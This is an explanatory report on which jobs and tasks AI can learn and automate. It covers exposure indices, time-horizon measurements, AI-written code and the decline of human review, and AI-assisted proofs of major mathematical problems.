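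People can also make some tasks easier to check. An answer key makes a difficult competition problem trivial to mark, and developers can write tests for a program or break an essay into points that another AI model can grade. Other tasks stay hard to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. O'Reilly warns that working out how to verify results might be harder than training the models.

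Whether a task can be checked automatically does not reliably predict whether AI can learn it. AI can learn tasks that nobody can check automatically, because some skill carries over from text or from other tasks. Language models, for example, could hold a conversation before companies trained them on checkable problems. An easy check also does not help much if every attempt is expensive. A plumber can see whether a pipe still leaks, but giving a robot a million practice attempts would require many pipes.

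Data matters as well as feedback. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents an economic model in which work produces data as a by-product. The data is specific to each task, although data from one task can also help with another. This favours automating tasks that many people already do on computers. In the version of the model where machines eventually do everything, the last tasks take a very long time to automate, because the share of tasks left to people falls as a power law. For example, if that share halved between years 10 and 20, it would take until year 40 to halve again.

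The best way to decide between evolutionary age and feedback is to look at tasks for which they give different predictions. Designing new tests of AI is a recent skill at which people differ a lot, so Erdil's rule predicts early automation. But the work can't be checked quickly, and the models METR tried did it badly. Driving uses old skills that most adults have, so the rule predicts late automation, but cars can record enormous amounts of data. Both cases favour data and feedback over evolutionary age, though Waymo needed many years of testing on public roads before driverless cars became common enough to worry drivers.

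### Which jobs AI could practise

*What Jobs Can AI Learn* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) applies the feedback test to every occupation in the United States. Its index is based on assessments of 17,951 O\*NET tasks by the AI model Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model first classified each task by whether it needs a body. About 44% of tasks did, and they scored zero because the index covers only training that happens in software.

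The model gave every other task eight scores from 1 to 10, where 10 is best for reinforcement learning. They cover:

- how reliably someone can verify the result
- how cheaply a computer can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information is in digital form
- how similar one case is to the next
- how few decisions depend on earlier ones
- how frequent and specific the feedback is
- how easily software can operate the tools
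- whether the task leaves something to grade, such as a document.

The task's index is then:

index = (average of the eight scores − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

A task with an average score of 5.5 gets 50. An occupation's index is the average for its tasks, with more weight on the important ones. Data entry keyers have the highest index, 76, just ahead of proofreaders and payroll clerks. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, score zero.

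Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index with a widely used exposure score that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, which is based on whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Across all occupations the correlation was 0.912, where 1 means the two measures rise and fall exactly together. When they recalculated both measures using only tasks that don't need a body, the correlation fell to 0.379. With the version of the older score that relied on human raters, it fell from 0.854 to −0.102. Both measures generally give manual work low scores, but their scores for office jobs are much less alike.

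Gas plant operators, power plant operators and railroad conductors score low on the older measure, because little of their work involves text, but high on the new one. Their instruments give immediate feedback, they choose from a limited set of actions, and a computer can simulate much of what they do. Chief executives and musicians score lower on the new measure than on the older one. A language model can speed up some of a chief executive's work, but people disagree about what counts as a good strategy, and nobody can rerun a company repeatedly to compare results. Microbiologists also score lower on the new measure, partly because their laboratory work is physical.

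The index could mislead someone who uses it to choose a job. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say this kind of training requires a setting that a computer can simulate, yet the index averages the simulation score with seven others. A task with the lowest possible score for simulation and 8 on the other seven measures would get 68, close to the scores of the top ten occupations. Two other AI models ranked jobs in nearly the same order, so the ratings are consistent, but they may still be wrong. Nobody has yet checked the index against actual automation.

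### A forecast that used these tests

In February 2025 the writer L Rudolf L published a scenario for the years up to 2040 that relies on much the same reasoning. In it, AI automates programming first, because programming is digital and valuable, has plenty of training data and often gives clear feedback. Mathematics follows quickly, since a computer can check a proof. AI becomes able to do most legal work by the end of 2025, but in many countries lawyers protect themselves with laws against automating it. Robots come last and are still clumsy in 2028, because collecting data in real homes and factories is slow and simulation is only a partial substitute.

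| Rudolf's forecast | What has happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning drives progress from 2025 | It became the major new stage of training that year | Right |
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2026 | Two companies' systems reached that level in 2025 | Right |
| AI can do most legal work by the end of 2025 | Narayanan still considered expert legal reasoning unsolved in early 2026 | Early |
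| The best models of late 2026 are weak at long tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 completed its 30-hour task on Fermat's Last Theorem | Late, at least for checkable work |
| Many countries approve fully driverless cars in 2029 | Driverless cars are already on some public roads | Possibly late |
| A company delivers its first 15,000 household robots in 2029 | Not yet due | Too soon to judge |

The predicted order, with programming first and then mathematics, has held up well. The forecast for law was probably too early, because legal work involves a lot of text but has few reliable checks. Rudolf expected general intelligence to make up for the lack of checks, but so far it has only partly done so. An employer could use the same method, but its dates for work without a good check would be much less certain than its dates for code.

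### Six tasks compared

The same tests apply to tasks within a single profession. The table gives rough scores from 0 to 2, where 2 is the most favourable to early automation. A lemma is a small result that mathematicians use to prove a larger one, and a brief is a written argument for a court.

| Task | Recent skill | Data to learn from | Cheap attempts | Quick, reliable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
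| Fixing a software bug | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Proving a lemma | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Drafting a brief | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Advising a client | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Driving a taxi | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Repairing a leak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Models have fewer written proofs than programs to learn from, but they can make up for this by practising with a proof checker. Software can check that the cases cited in a legal brief exist and that the quotations are accurate, but it cannot determine which of two sound arguments would persuade a judge.

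Advising a client scores much lower than drafting, although the same solicitor may do both. Consultations are confidential, so few recordings are available for training. The outcome may take years to appear, and even then nobody knows what would have happened with different advice.

A self-driving taxi company can collect data from every trip and train its software in a simulator. But serious accidents are too rare to provide much feedback, and the simulator may leave out the unusual situations that cause them.

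Advising a client and repairing a leak both have a total of 2, but different advances would change their scores. Cheaper robots and realistic simulations of pipes would make plumbing easier for a machine to learn, but not legal advice. AI's progress on work that nobody can check quickly is more relevant to a solicitor.

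## Ranking occupations by exposure, and what the rankings miss

Most rankings of occupations by AI exposure use the same method. Researchers take each occupation's task list from O\*NET, score each task by whether AI could speed it up, and average the scores, usually giving more weight to the tasks that matter most or take the most time.

The standard labels belong to the score by Eloundou and colleagues mentioned earlier, which asks whether AI could halve the time a task takes with no loss of quality. In 2023 they had people and the AI model GPT-4 apply the labels. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, use the same four labels:

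- E0: AI cannot halve the time (score 0)
- E1: a general-purpose AI system can halve it unaided (score 1)
- E2: AI can halve it only with extra software or access to company systems (score 0.5)
- E3: AI can halve it only if it also interprets images (score 0.5).

The table applies the labels to an imaginary paralegal, who prepares documents and evidence for a lawyer.

| Task | Share of working time | Label | Score |
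|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters and standard documents | 35% | E1 | 1 |
| Searching the firm's case files | 25% | E2 | 0.5 |
| Sorting photographs and scanned evidence | 10% | E3 | 0.5 |
| Interviewing witnesses | 20% | E0 | 0 |
| Delivering papers to court | 10% | E0 | 0 |

exposure = (0.35 × 1) + (0.25 × 0.5) + (0.10 × 0.5) + (0.30 × 0) = 0.525

This doesn't mean AI will do 52.5% of the job. If AI exactly halved the drafting time and did nothing else, the paralegal would save 17.5% of the week.

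The half credit for E2 and E3 is a judgement that affects the score, which would be 0.35 with no credit and 0.70 with full credit. The labels also go out of date. If AI can now search the files through the paralegal's ordinary office software, that task moves to E1 and the score rises to 0.65.

### What the main rankings put on top

In 2013, before today's language models existed, Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. They found that 47% of US jobs were in occupations with a probability above 70%. They expected computers to struggle with handling objects in cluttered places, creative work and social skills, so they gave telemarketers 99% and oral surgeons 0.4%.

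*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared these probabilities with changes in US employment from 2019 to 2024 in 70 occupations. Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in low-risk ones. The high-risk group shrank less than the moderate-risk group only because it included people who work as fashion and other models, whose employment rose 131% despite a 98% probability of automation. Without them, employment in the high-risk group also fell by about 6%. Telemarketing jobs fell by 51%.

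So the ranking was roughly right about which jobs would shrink, but the evidence is thin. The averages give a tiny occupation as much weight as a huge one, and the period includes the pandemic. The 70 occupations also come from the two ends of a separate Microsoft ranking, so they aren't a fair sample of all jobs.

Newer rankings rate office and language work as most exposed. Some use records of what people do with AI. Microsoft's ranking draws on 200,000 conversations with its assistant Copilot, and Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) draws on use of Claude. The rankings use different scales, so the scores below cannot be compared across rows.

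| Ranking | What it measures | Example of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Chance that computers could do the job | Telemarketers, 99% |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Work that AI could do in half the time | Court reporters, 0.96 |
| Microsoft | Work activities that Copilot helps with successfully | Interpreters and translators, 0.49 |
| Anthropic | Feasible tasks for which people use Claude | Computer programming, nearly 75% of tasks |
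| Mouchel and colleagues | Eloundou's test, updated for 2026 | Market research analysts, 0.89 |

Data entry keyers rank highest on the reinforcement-learning index described earlier. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in August 2026, combines five measures to sort occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. BLS warns that the groups are not forecasts of employment, pay or adoption.

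Combining the five measures helps less than it seems to, because three of them rely on Eloundou's test and agree partly for that reason. One is Eloundou's own measure, another applies the same test with an older AI model, and Anthropic's counts Claude use only for tasks that Eloundou's scores rate as feasible.

### How the choice of measure changes the count

Mouchel and colleagues built an open index to find out how much such choices matter. Seven AI models that anyone can download labelled 18,796 O\*NET tasks. For each task, the models received related news and research, and had to break the task into steps and judge it by the step that takes up most of the time. One version of the index gives the models equal weight, and another weights them to fit observed Claude use more closely.

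The table shows how many million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Credit for E2 and E3 | Eloundou's 2023 scores | Open index | Open index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The share of workers counted as exposed under the 2023 labels therefore ranges from about 4% to 57%, depending only on how much credit is given for software that nobody has built yet. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much to give, because it depends on what the index is for. An employer planning next year's training should probably give such software little credit, while a student planning a forty-year career should give it much more.

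The scores of individual occupations also change a lot. In the version fitted to Claude use, the score for paralegals rises from 0.53 to 0.86, while the score for general pediatricians falls from 0.48 to 0.05 and the score for court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21.

The new index is better than Eloundou's 2023 scores at identifying the tasks for which people use Claude. Among tasks that Eloundou's scores rate as feasible, those scores rank a task with recorded use above one without 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the versions of the new index, the figure is 64% to 67%. But use of one company's product is an imperfect test, and no panel of workers has checked the labels. Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico have raised a broader concern, described in Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, that scores made with language models fluctuate.

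### Tests on real work

Researchers can give AI a task and have experienced workers judge the result, instead of asking whether AI could do it. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* for more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks that involve text. They wrote up to two realistic examples of each task and gave each example to five of 41 AI models. Workers who knew the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits.

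Across all the models, 60% of the answers met that minimum, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, about 50%. Installation, maintenance and repair tasks had the highest, 69%, but these jobs usually rank low on exposure because little of the work is text.

Mertens and colleagues also asked whether workers will get any warning. If AI's success rate drops sharply once tasks exceed a certain length, each better model will suddenly be able to do a new band of longer tasks, a pattern they call a crashing wave. If the rate falls slowly with length, each better model will improve a little at everything, like a rising tide.

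Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide, with AI's success rate only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks that take a person ten times as long. METR's tests, mostly of software and research tasks, show a much steeper drop. If AI succeeds at 50% of tasks of a given length, it would succeed at about 43% of tasks ten times as long on the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, and about 25% on METR's.

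On text tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will do most of these tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

The tests were easier than real jobs in one important way, because the prompt contained everything the model needed. The models didn't have to find files, use software or talk to colleagues, and their answers were limited to 700 words.

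Results differ for whole projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents' work on real, paid freelance projects was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, which gives about 21% for two other leading models.

That looks more like a wave, but steady progress on parts of a project can produce a jump in finished projects. Suppose a project has 20 parts and fails if any one is wrong. An agent that gets each part right 83% of the time will finish about 2.5% of projects, and one that does so 96% of the time will finish about 44%. A freelancer who saw agents fail at almost every project in 2025 had little warning of the jump. The failure rate for each part would still have dropped by three-quarters in thirteen months, much faster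 than Mertens and colleagues estimated for their tasks, where failures halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Their forecast for 2030 may therefore be too cautious.

### From ability to use

People use AI for much less than it could do. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that language models could speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but Claude use covers only 33%. Part of the gap is probably habit, and part is use of other companies' models. Using AI can also cost more than it saves, even when each attempt is very cheap.

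Suppose a task takes $30 of a person's time. An AI attempt costs $1, checking it costs $6, and a person redoes every failure by hand. Assume for now that the check catches every error.

cost with AI = attempt + checking + (failure rate × cost of a person)

| Failure rate | Cost of checking | Cost with AI | Cheaper than a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $6 | $1 + $6 + $6 = $13 | Yes |
| 80% | $6 | $1 + $6 + $24 = $31 | No |
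| 20% | $25 | $1 + $25 + $6 = $32 | No |

AI saves money if it fails less than about 77% of the time when each check costs $6, but it has to fail less than about 13% of the time when each check costs $25. An employer can therefore profit from an unreliable model where checking is cheap, but not from a fairly good one where checking takes nearly as long as the work.

Checking also becomes a larger share of the cost as AI improves. If the failure rate falls to 5% and checking still costs $6, the total is $8.50, and checking is 71% of it. Making the attempt free would save only $1.

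Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model on this imbalance. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making it cheaper to have AI do a task, but checking still needs people, so their checking time becomes the scarce input. In the model, the cost of checking a task is:

cost of checking = expert's pay × time until the result is known ÷ expert's experience

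More experienced people check work faster, but their checks aren't always cheaper. An expert who checks twice as fast but earns three times as much costs 50% more per check. Catalini and colleagues add that people learn to check work by doing junior tasks, so automating those tasks could leave fewer experts later.

Firms may respond by not checking at all. In the example with $25 checks, suppose each error that gets through costs the firm $100. At a 20% failure rate, unchecked AI costs $21 on average ($1 + 0.2 × $100), which is less than the $30 for a person. The firm saves even more if customers bear part of the damage.

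The argument is strongest for work like legal strategy, where results take years to appear, and weaker where developers can write tests or use a proof checker. Catalini and colleagues count any check that a computer can do reliably as ordinary automated work, so their scarce input is, by definition, the checking that computers cannot do. The model can't be used to predict how much of that checking will remain. They also warn against using one AI system to check another, because both may miss the same errors.

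### Physical work, legal limits and demand

Exposure scores are crude for physical work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga found that a single rule that gives zero to every task involving the physical world matches 81% of GPT-4's 2023 ratings of which tasks had no exposure. So the standard measure largely separates desk work from everything else. It cannot show that a robot might stack boxes in a warehouse long before it can repair a pipe in an old house.

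To separate the obstacles, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga had three AI models rate tasks from 0 to 4 on how much judgement they need, how hard the physical part is, and how far rules restrict the use of AI. They also split up tasks that O\*NET combines. One entry for chiropractors covers reading medical histories, examining patients and making a diagnosis. The models rated reading histories as needing some judgement and few physical skills, with no legal barrier. They rated examining and diagnosing as needing expert judgement, physically difficult and restricted by law.

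By this method, tasks that take up 40.2% of US working time are within AI's reach, need no physical action and face no serious rule against using AI. Professional standards, laws and the need for a morally responsible person, as in sworn testimony, keep AI out of another 19.6%. The ratings still group some different kinds of work together. For example, a diagnosis based on X-rays and test results got the same physical score as the examination, though it may need no physical skill.

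A law can protect an occupation without protecting most of its jobs. Most US jurisdictions require a person to certify a court transcript, for instance, but if AI produces the transcripts, one court reporter could certify many more. Whether the other reporters keep their jobs depends partly on how many more transcripts people buy when the price falls.

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), published by OpenAI, also accounts for demand. It sorts 921 US occupations by how much of the work AI can do, whether a person must remain involved, and whether lower prices would bring in enough new customers. The examples come from OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026).

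| Group | Share of jobs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers |
| Will reorganise, perhaps with fewer workers | 24% | Lawyers, accountants, software developers |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | Tutors, personal financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | Electricians, plumbers |

Suppose AI lets each worker produce 10% more and the price falls by 10%. If the elasticity of demand is 0.4, about what Richmond reports for teachers, customers buy 4% more and employers need about 5% fewer workers (1.04 ÷ 1.10 = 0.945). If the elasticity is 1.5, customers buy 15% more and employers need about 5% more workers.

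The elasticities are the weakest part of the framework because they are GPT-5.4's estimates, not measurements of customer behavior. For instance, Richmond lists software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which should help them grow, but OpenAI cites them as an example of a group where demand won't grow enough to absorb the gains. The two documents therefore have opposite implications for a student deciding whether to learn programming.

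## Programming and mathematics

AI has gone further in programming and mathematics than in other fields, largely because a computer can check many of the results. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI's abilities and found it in three measures, which mostly covered these two fields. The two fields offer early evidence of what happens to skilled people when a machine can do the central part of their work.

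### The parts of a programmer's work

Suppose a dental practice wants patients to be able to move their appointments online. Someone has to decide that this is worth building before other features, such as automatic reminders, and someone has to specify how it works, including whether a patient can cancel an hour beforehand and who gets the free slot. Then a programmer writes and tests the code, a colleague reviews it, and somebody maintains it for years as phones and browsers change.

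AI now writes most of the code at some companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that labels the pull requests (proposed changes to code) that AI wrote. The share of pull requests written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026. The table is a rough guide to how the work is now divided at companies that use AI heavily.

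| Part of the work | What AI does | What people mostly do |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | Summarises requests, builds quick prototypes | Choose, and answer for the choice |
| Specifying | Turns a short request into a detailed plan | Settle what the request left open |
| Writing | Most new code | Handle unusual or very old systems |
| Testing | Writes and runs tests | Decide which failures matter |
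| Reviewing | Comments on most changes | Approve many changes, read some closely |
| Maintaining | Fixes bugs, updates components | Work out what old code is for |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of work in the company's own research. It reports that by September, OpenAI's systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to release a system. The limit to well-defined tasks matters because defining the task is a large part of the work in most software projects.

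### How long a task AI can do

METR's *time horizon* measures how long a task an AI model can complete without help. The length is the time a skilled person needs, however long the machine takes. METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The table shows some of the estimates that METR (2026) published in January.

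| Model | Released | Time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1¾ hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3½ hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5⅓ hours | 3 to 12 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026. They used a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the older ones. They estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

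An employer still can't leave a model alone for three working days and expect it to finish the job. The slope in METR's earlier tests corresponds to a k of about 0.48. If the newest models have the same slope, a model with a 27-hour horizon will fail a quarter of the tasks that take a person 2.7 hours.

The horizons are also less certain than the trend. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the other times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a measured 27 hours could really be 12 or 62.

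Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes humans. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All the growth since early 2025 has been in the harder range.

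Models do much worse on the tasks that companies give them. The ratios that Naam reports imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes in the company's own work, and Google's on tasks of about 9 minutes. METR's tasks are self-contained, while work in a company often depends on things nobody wrote down. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses. METR's figure is the better guide to what a model can do once somebody has prepared the task and a way to check it, but it leaves out the time that preparation takes.

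### More code, and slightly more software

Early AI tools only suggested the next few lines of code. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials of such a tool, covering 4,867 developers, and found that developers completed 26% more tasks with it. Two studies published in 2026 measure what happened when AI began to write whole code changes.

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (changes accepted into the company's code). The company paid for AI tools without limits, so its results are probably better than average. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

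The company met the target in the tenth month. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To find out how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, and subtracted the change among other developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They estimated that AI raised output by about 46%. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as the developer used it more.

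That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two methods that compare each developer only with colleagues who hadn't yet started gave gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically clear. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't appear to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise.

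The gains were similar for junior and senior engineers but differed by the age of the code. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022. In older ones the gain was 12%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A programmer who understands a fifteen-year-old payroll system may therefore be harder to replace than one who builds new websites. However, the newer code also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference.

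Monthly spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 for each pull request. That is much less than a programmer's time would cost, but the study doesn't measure what each change was worth.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more of the steps between writing code and delivering it to customers. They used data on AI use and records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare developers who adopted a new kind of AI tool with similar developers who didn't. The number of commits (saved changes to code) rose 40% with tools that complete lines, 140% once developers also had agents that work alongside them, and 180% once they had agents that work alone.

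The effect shrank at each later stage. The figures for projects and releases come from a summary by MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works.

| Stage | Increase with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Coding activity | Up to 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

The drop is even steeper when measured from lines of code. For agents that work alongside a developer, IT Brew reports 741% more lines, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate rise in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total use.

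The two studies are compatible because a pull request is an intermediate step in software development. A company can double its pull requests while its customers notice a much smaller difference. He and colleagues checked that the extra changes were real work, but they say this check doesn't show the code's value.

### Where the new bottleneck is

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula from economics shows how strong this limit is. Let C be the amount of coding and H the amount of other work that people do, and suppose the two are equally important:

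output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If C and H are both 1, output is 1. If AI raises C to 2.8, an increase of 180%, output rises only to 1.24. With unlimited coding, it would reach 1.26. But if C stays at 2.8 and people double H, output rises to 2.27. The equal weights are invented, but with any similar numbers, a company that already has good coding tools gains little from better ones.

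Part of H is review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers rose to 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The company coped mostly by having AI review the code. The share of changes that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to about 21%.

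People show the same habit in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of accepted pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

So far, human review has decreased at He and colleagues' company without a rise in the rate of reversed changes. But a company reverses a change only if somebody notices a problem, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. If the rate of reversals is a fair measure of quality, people who mainly review routine code are in a weaker position than a simple bottleneck argument implies, because employers have a reason to automate a bottleneck.

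After review, somebody still has to decide that a product is ready and persuade people to use it. Users have limited time, which may be why more apps haven't led to more use. The marketplace figures miss some useful output because they exclude software that companies write for themselves. Still, a student who learns to program to build an app will probably find it harder to get users than to write the app.

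### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians can now write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each statement must be exact, and each step must follow from definitions, earlier theorems or basic rules of logic.

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a number is even if it equals some number added to itself. The proof goes like this:

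1. Since a and b are even, a = r + r and b = s + s for some numbers r and s.
2. To show that a + b is even, the proof has to supply a number t such that a + b = t + t.
3. It supplies t = r + s.
4. Lean checks that r + r + s + s = (r + s) + (r + s), and accepts the proof.

If step 3 used t = r × s, Lean would report an error in step 4. An AI model can make thousands of attempts and find out for certain which ones worked, without a mathematician reading any of them. The result also holds for every even number, whereas a program test checks only the inputs that somebody tried.

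Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. If "even" were defined wrongly, a flawless proof would establish the wrong fact. Experts therefore have to get the definitions and the statement right. They had done this for the Riemann hypothesis before AI found a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

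Unlike mathematical problems, programming tasks rarely come with a complete and exact specification. Nobody writes one for a dental practice's appointment system, for example, and the dentist would probably change it after a week. This is one reason AI can complete a famous proof and still write office software that disappoints the office manager.

### Who did what in two famous proofs

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood cases, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is ½. If the hypothesis is true, a known formula gives the number of primes up to x with an error that grows hardly faster than the square root of x. For example,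 there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the square root of a trillion is a million.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported the first attempt with AI. Its model Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a related result and wrote it up as a paper. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then worked out what was new in the paper and how it related to earlier research, while another employee worked with Claude on a version in Lean.

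Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. People had chosen the problem long before, and Alpöge chose the approach, at least at the start. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The work took about six weeks, according to the Chinese news article *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (DeepTech, 2026).

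The result was 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed the result the next day with several proof-checking programs. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed that one too in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

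People still had to explain the proof. Alpöge released no ordinary paper with it, and Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that it is more than 250,000 pages long. Almost everyone already believed the hypothesis, so confirming it changed little. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution should require new mathematics or a new link between distant fields. Williams reports that mathematicians expect to spend months looking for such ideas in the proof.

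A rival proof is written for people to read, but mathematicians are still working through it and don't yet know whether it is right. Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked on the hypothesis independently for almost twelve years, wrote the 900-page draft without AI. Before AI, one proof usually gave mathematicians both certainty and understanding, so they didn't have to seek them separately.

People and AI divided the work in a similar way when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. It was one of seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize, so people had again chosen the target and agreed on its importance long before the model worked on it. OpenAI decided to use an advanced model on the problem, and the model helped find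 the solution.

This time people were left to argue over credit as well as do the explaining. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on a rival proof, and in November they announced a stronger result. Both groups had resources or staff from AI companies. A mathematician without that support might have chosen the same problem and still finished last.

In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. If an expert needed one month to understand each result and explain it to others, one person would need about 59 years to get through them all. There is plenty of such work to do, but nobody has yet said who would pay for it.

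### What young mathematicians expect

People without a permanent job have the most at stake. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) wrote a questionnaire for their own mathematics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but it spread much further. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* reports anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions in at least five countries.

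About 70% of the young mathematicians surveyed said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) also reports that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post. Nearly everyone answered before OpenAI released its 706 results, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after that.

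DeepTech reports that more than half of those who used AI in their research didn't like doing so, yet over 60% paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents, or roughly 46 people, spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, or $2,400 a year from a student's or postdoc's income.

The survey can't show how many will leave. Worried people were probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about AI passed between departments. A lower chance of staying could also mean a drop from 90% to 80%, in which case most would still stay. But the direction is clear enough for a university to take seriously, because young people can leave years before any department cuts a post.

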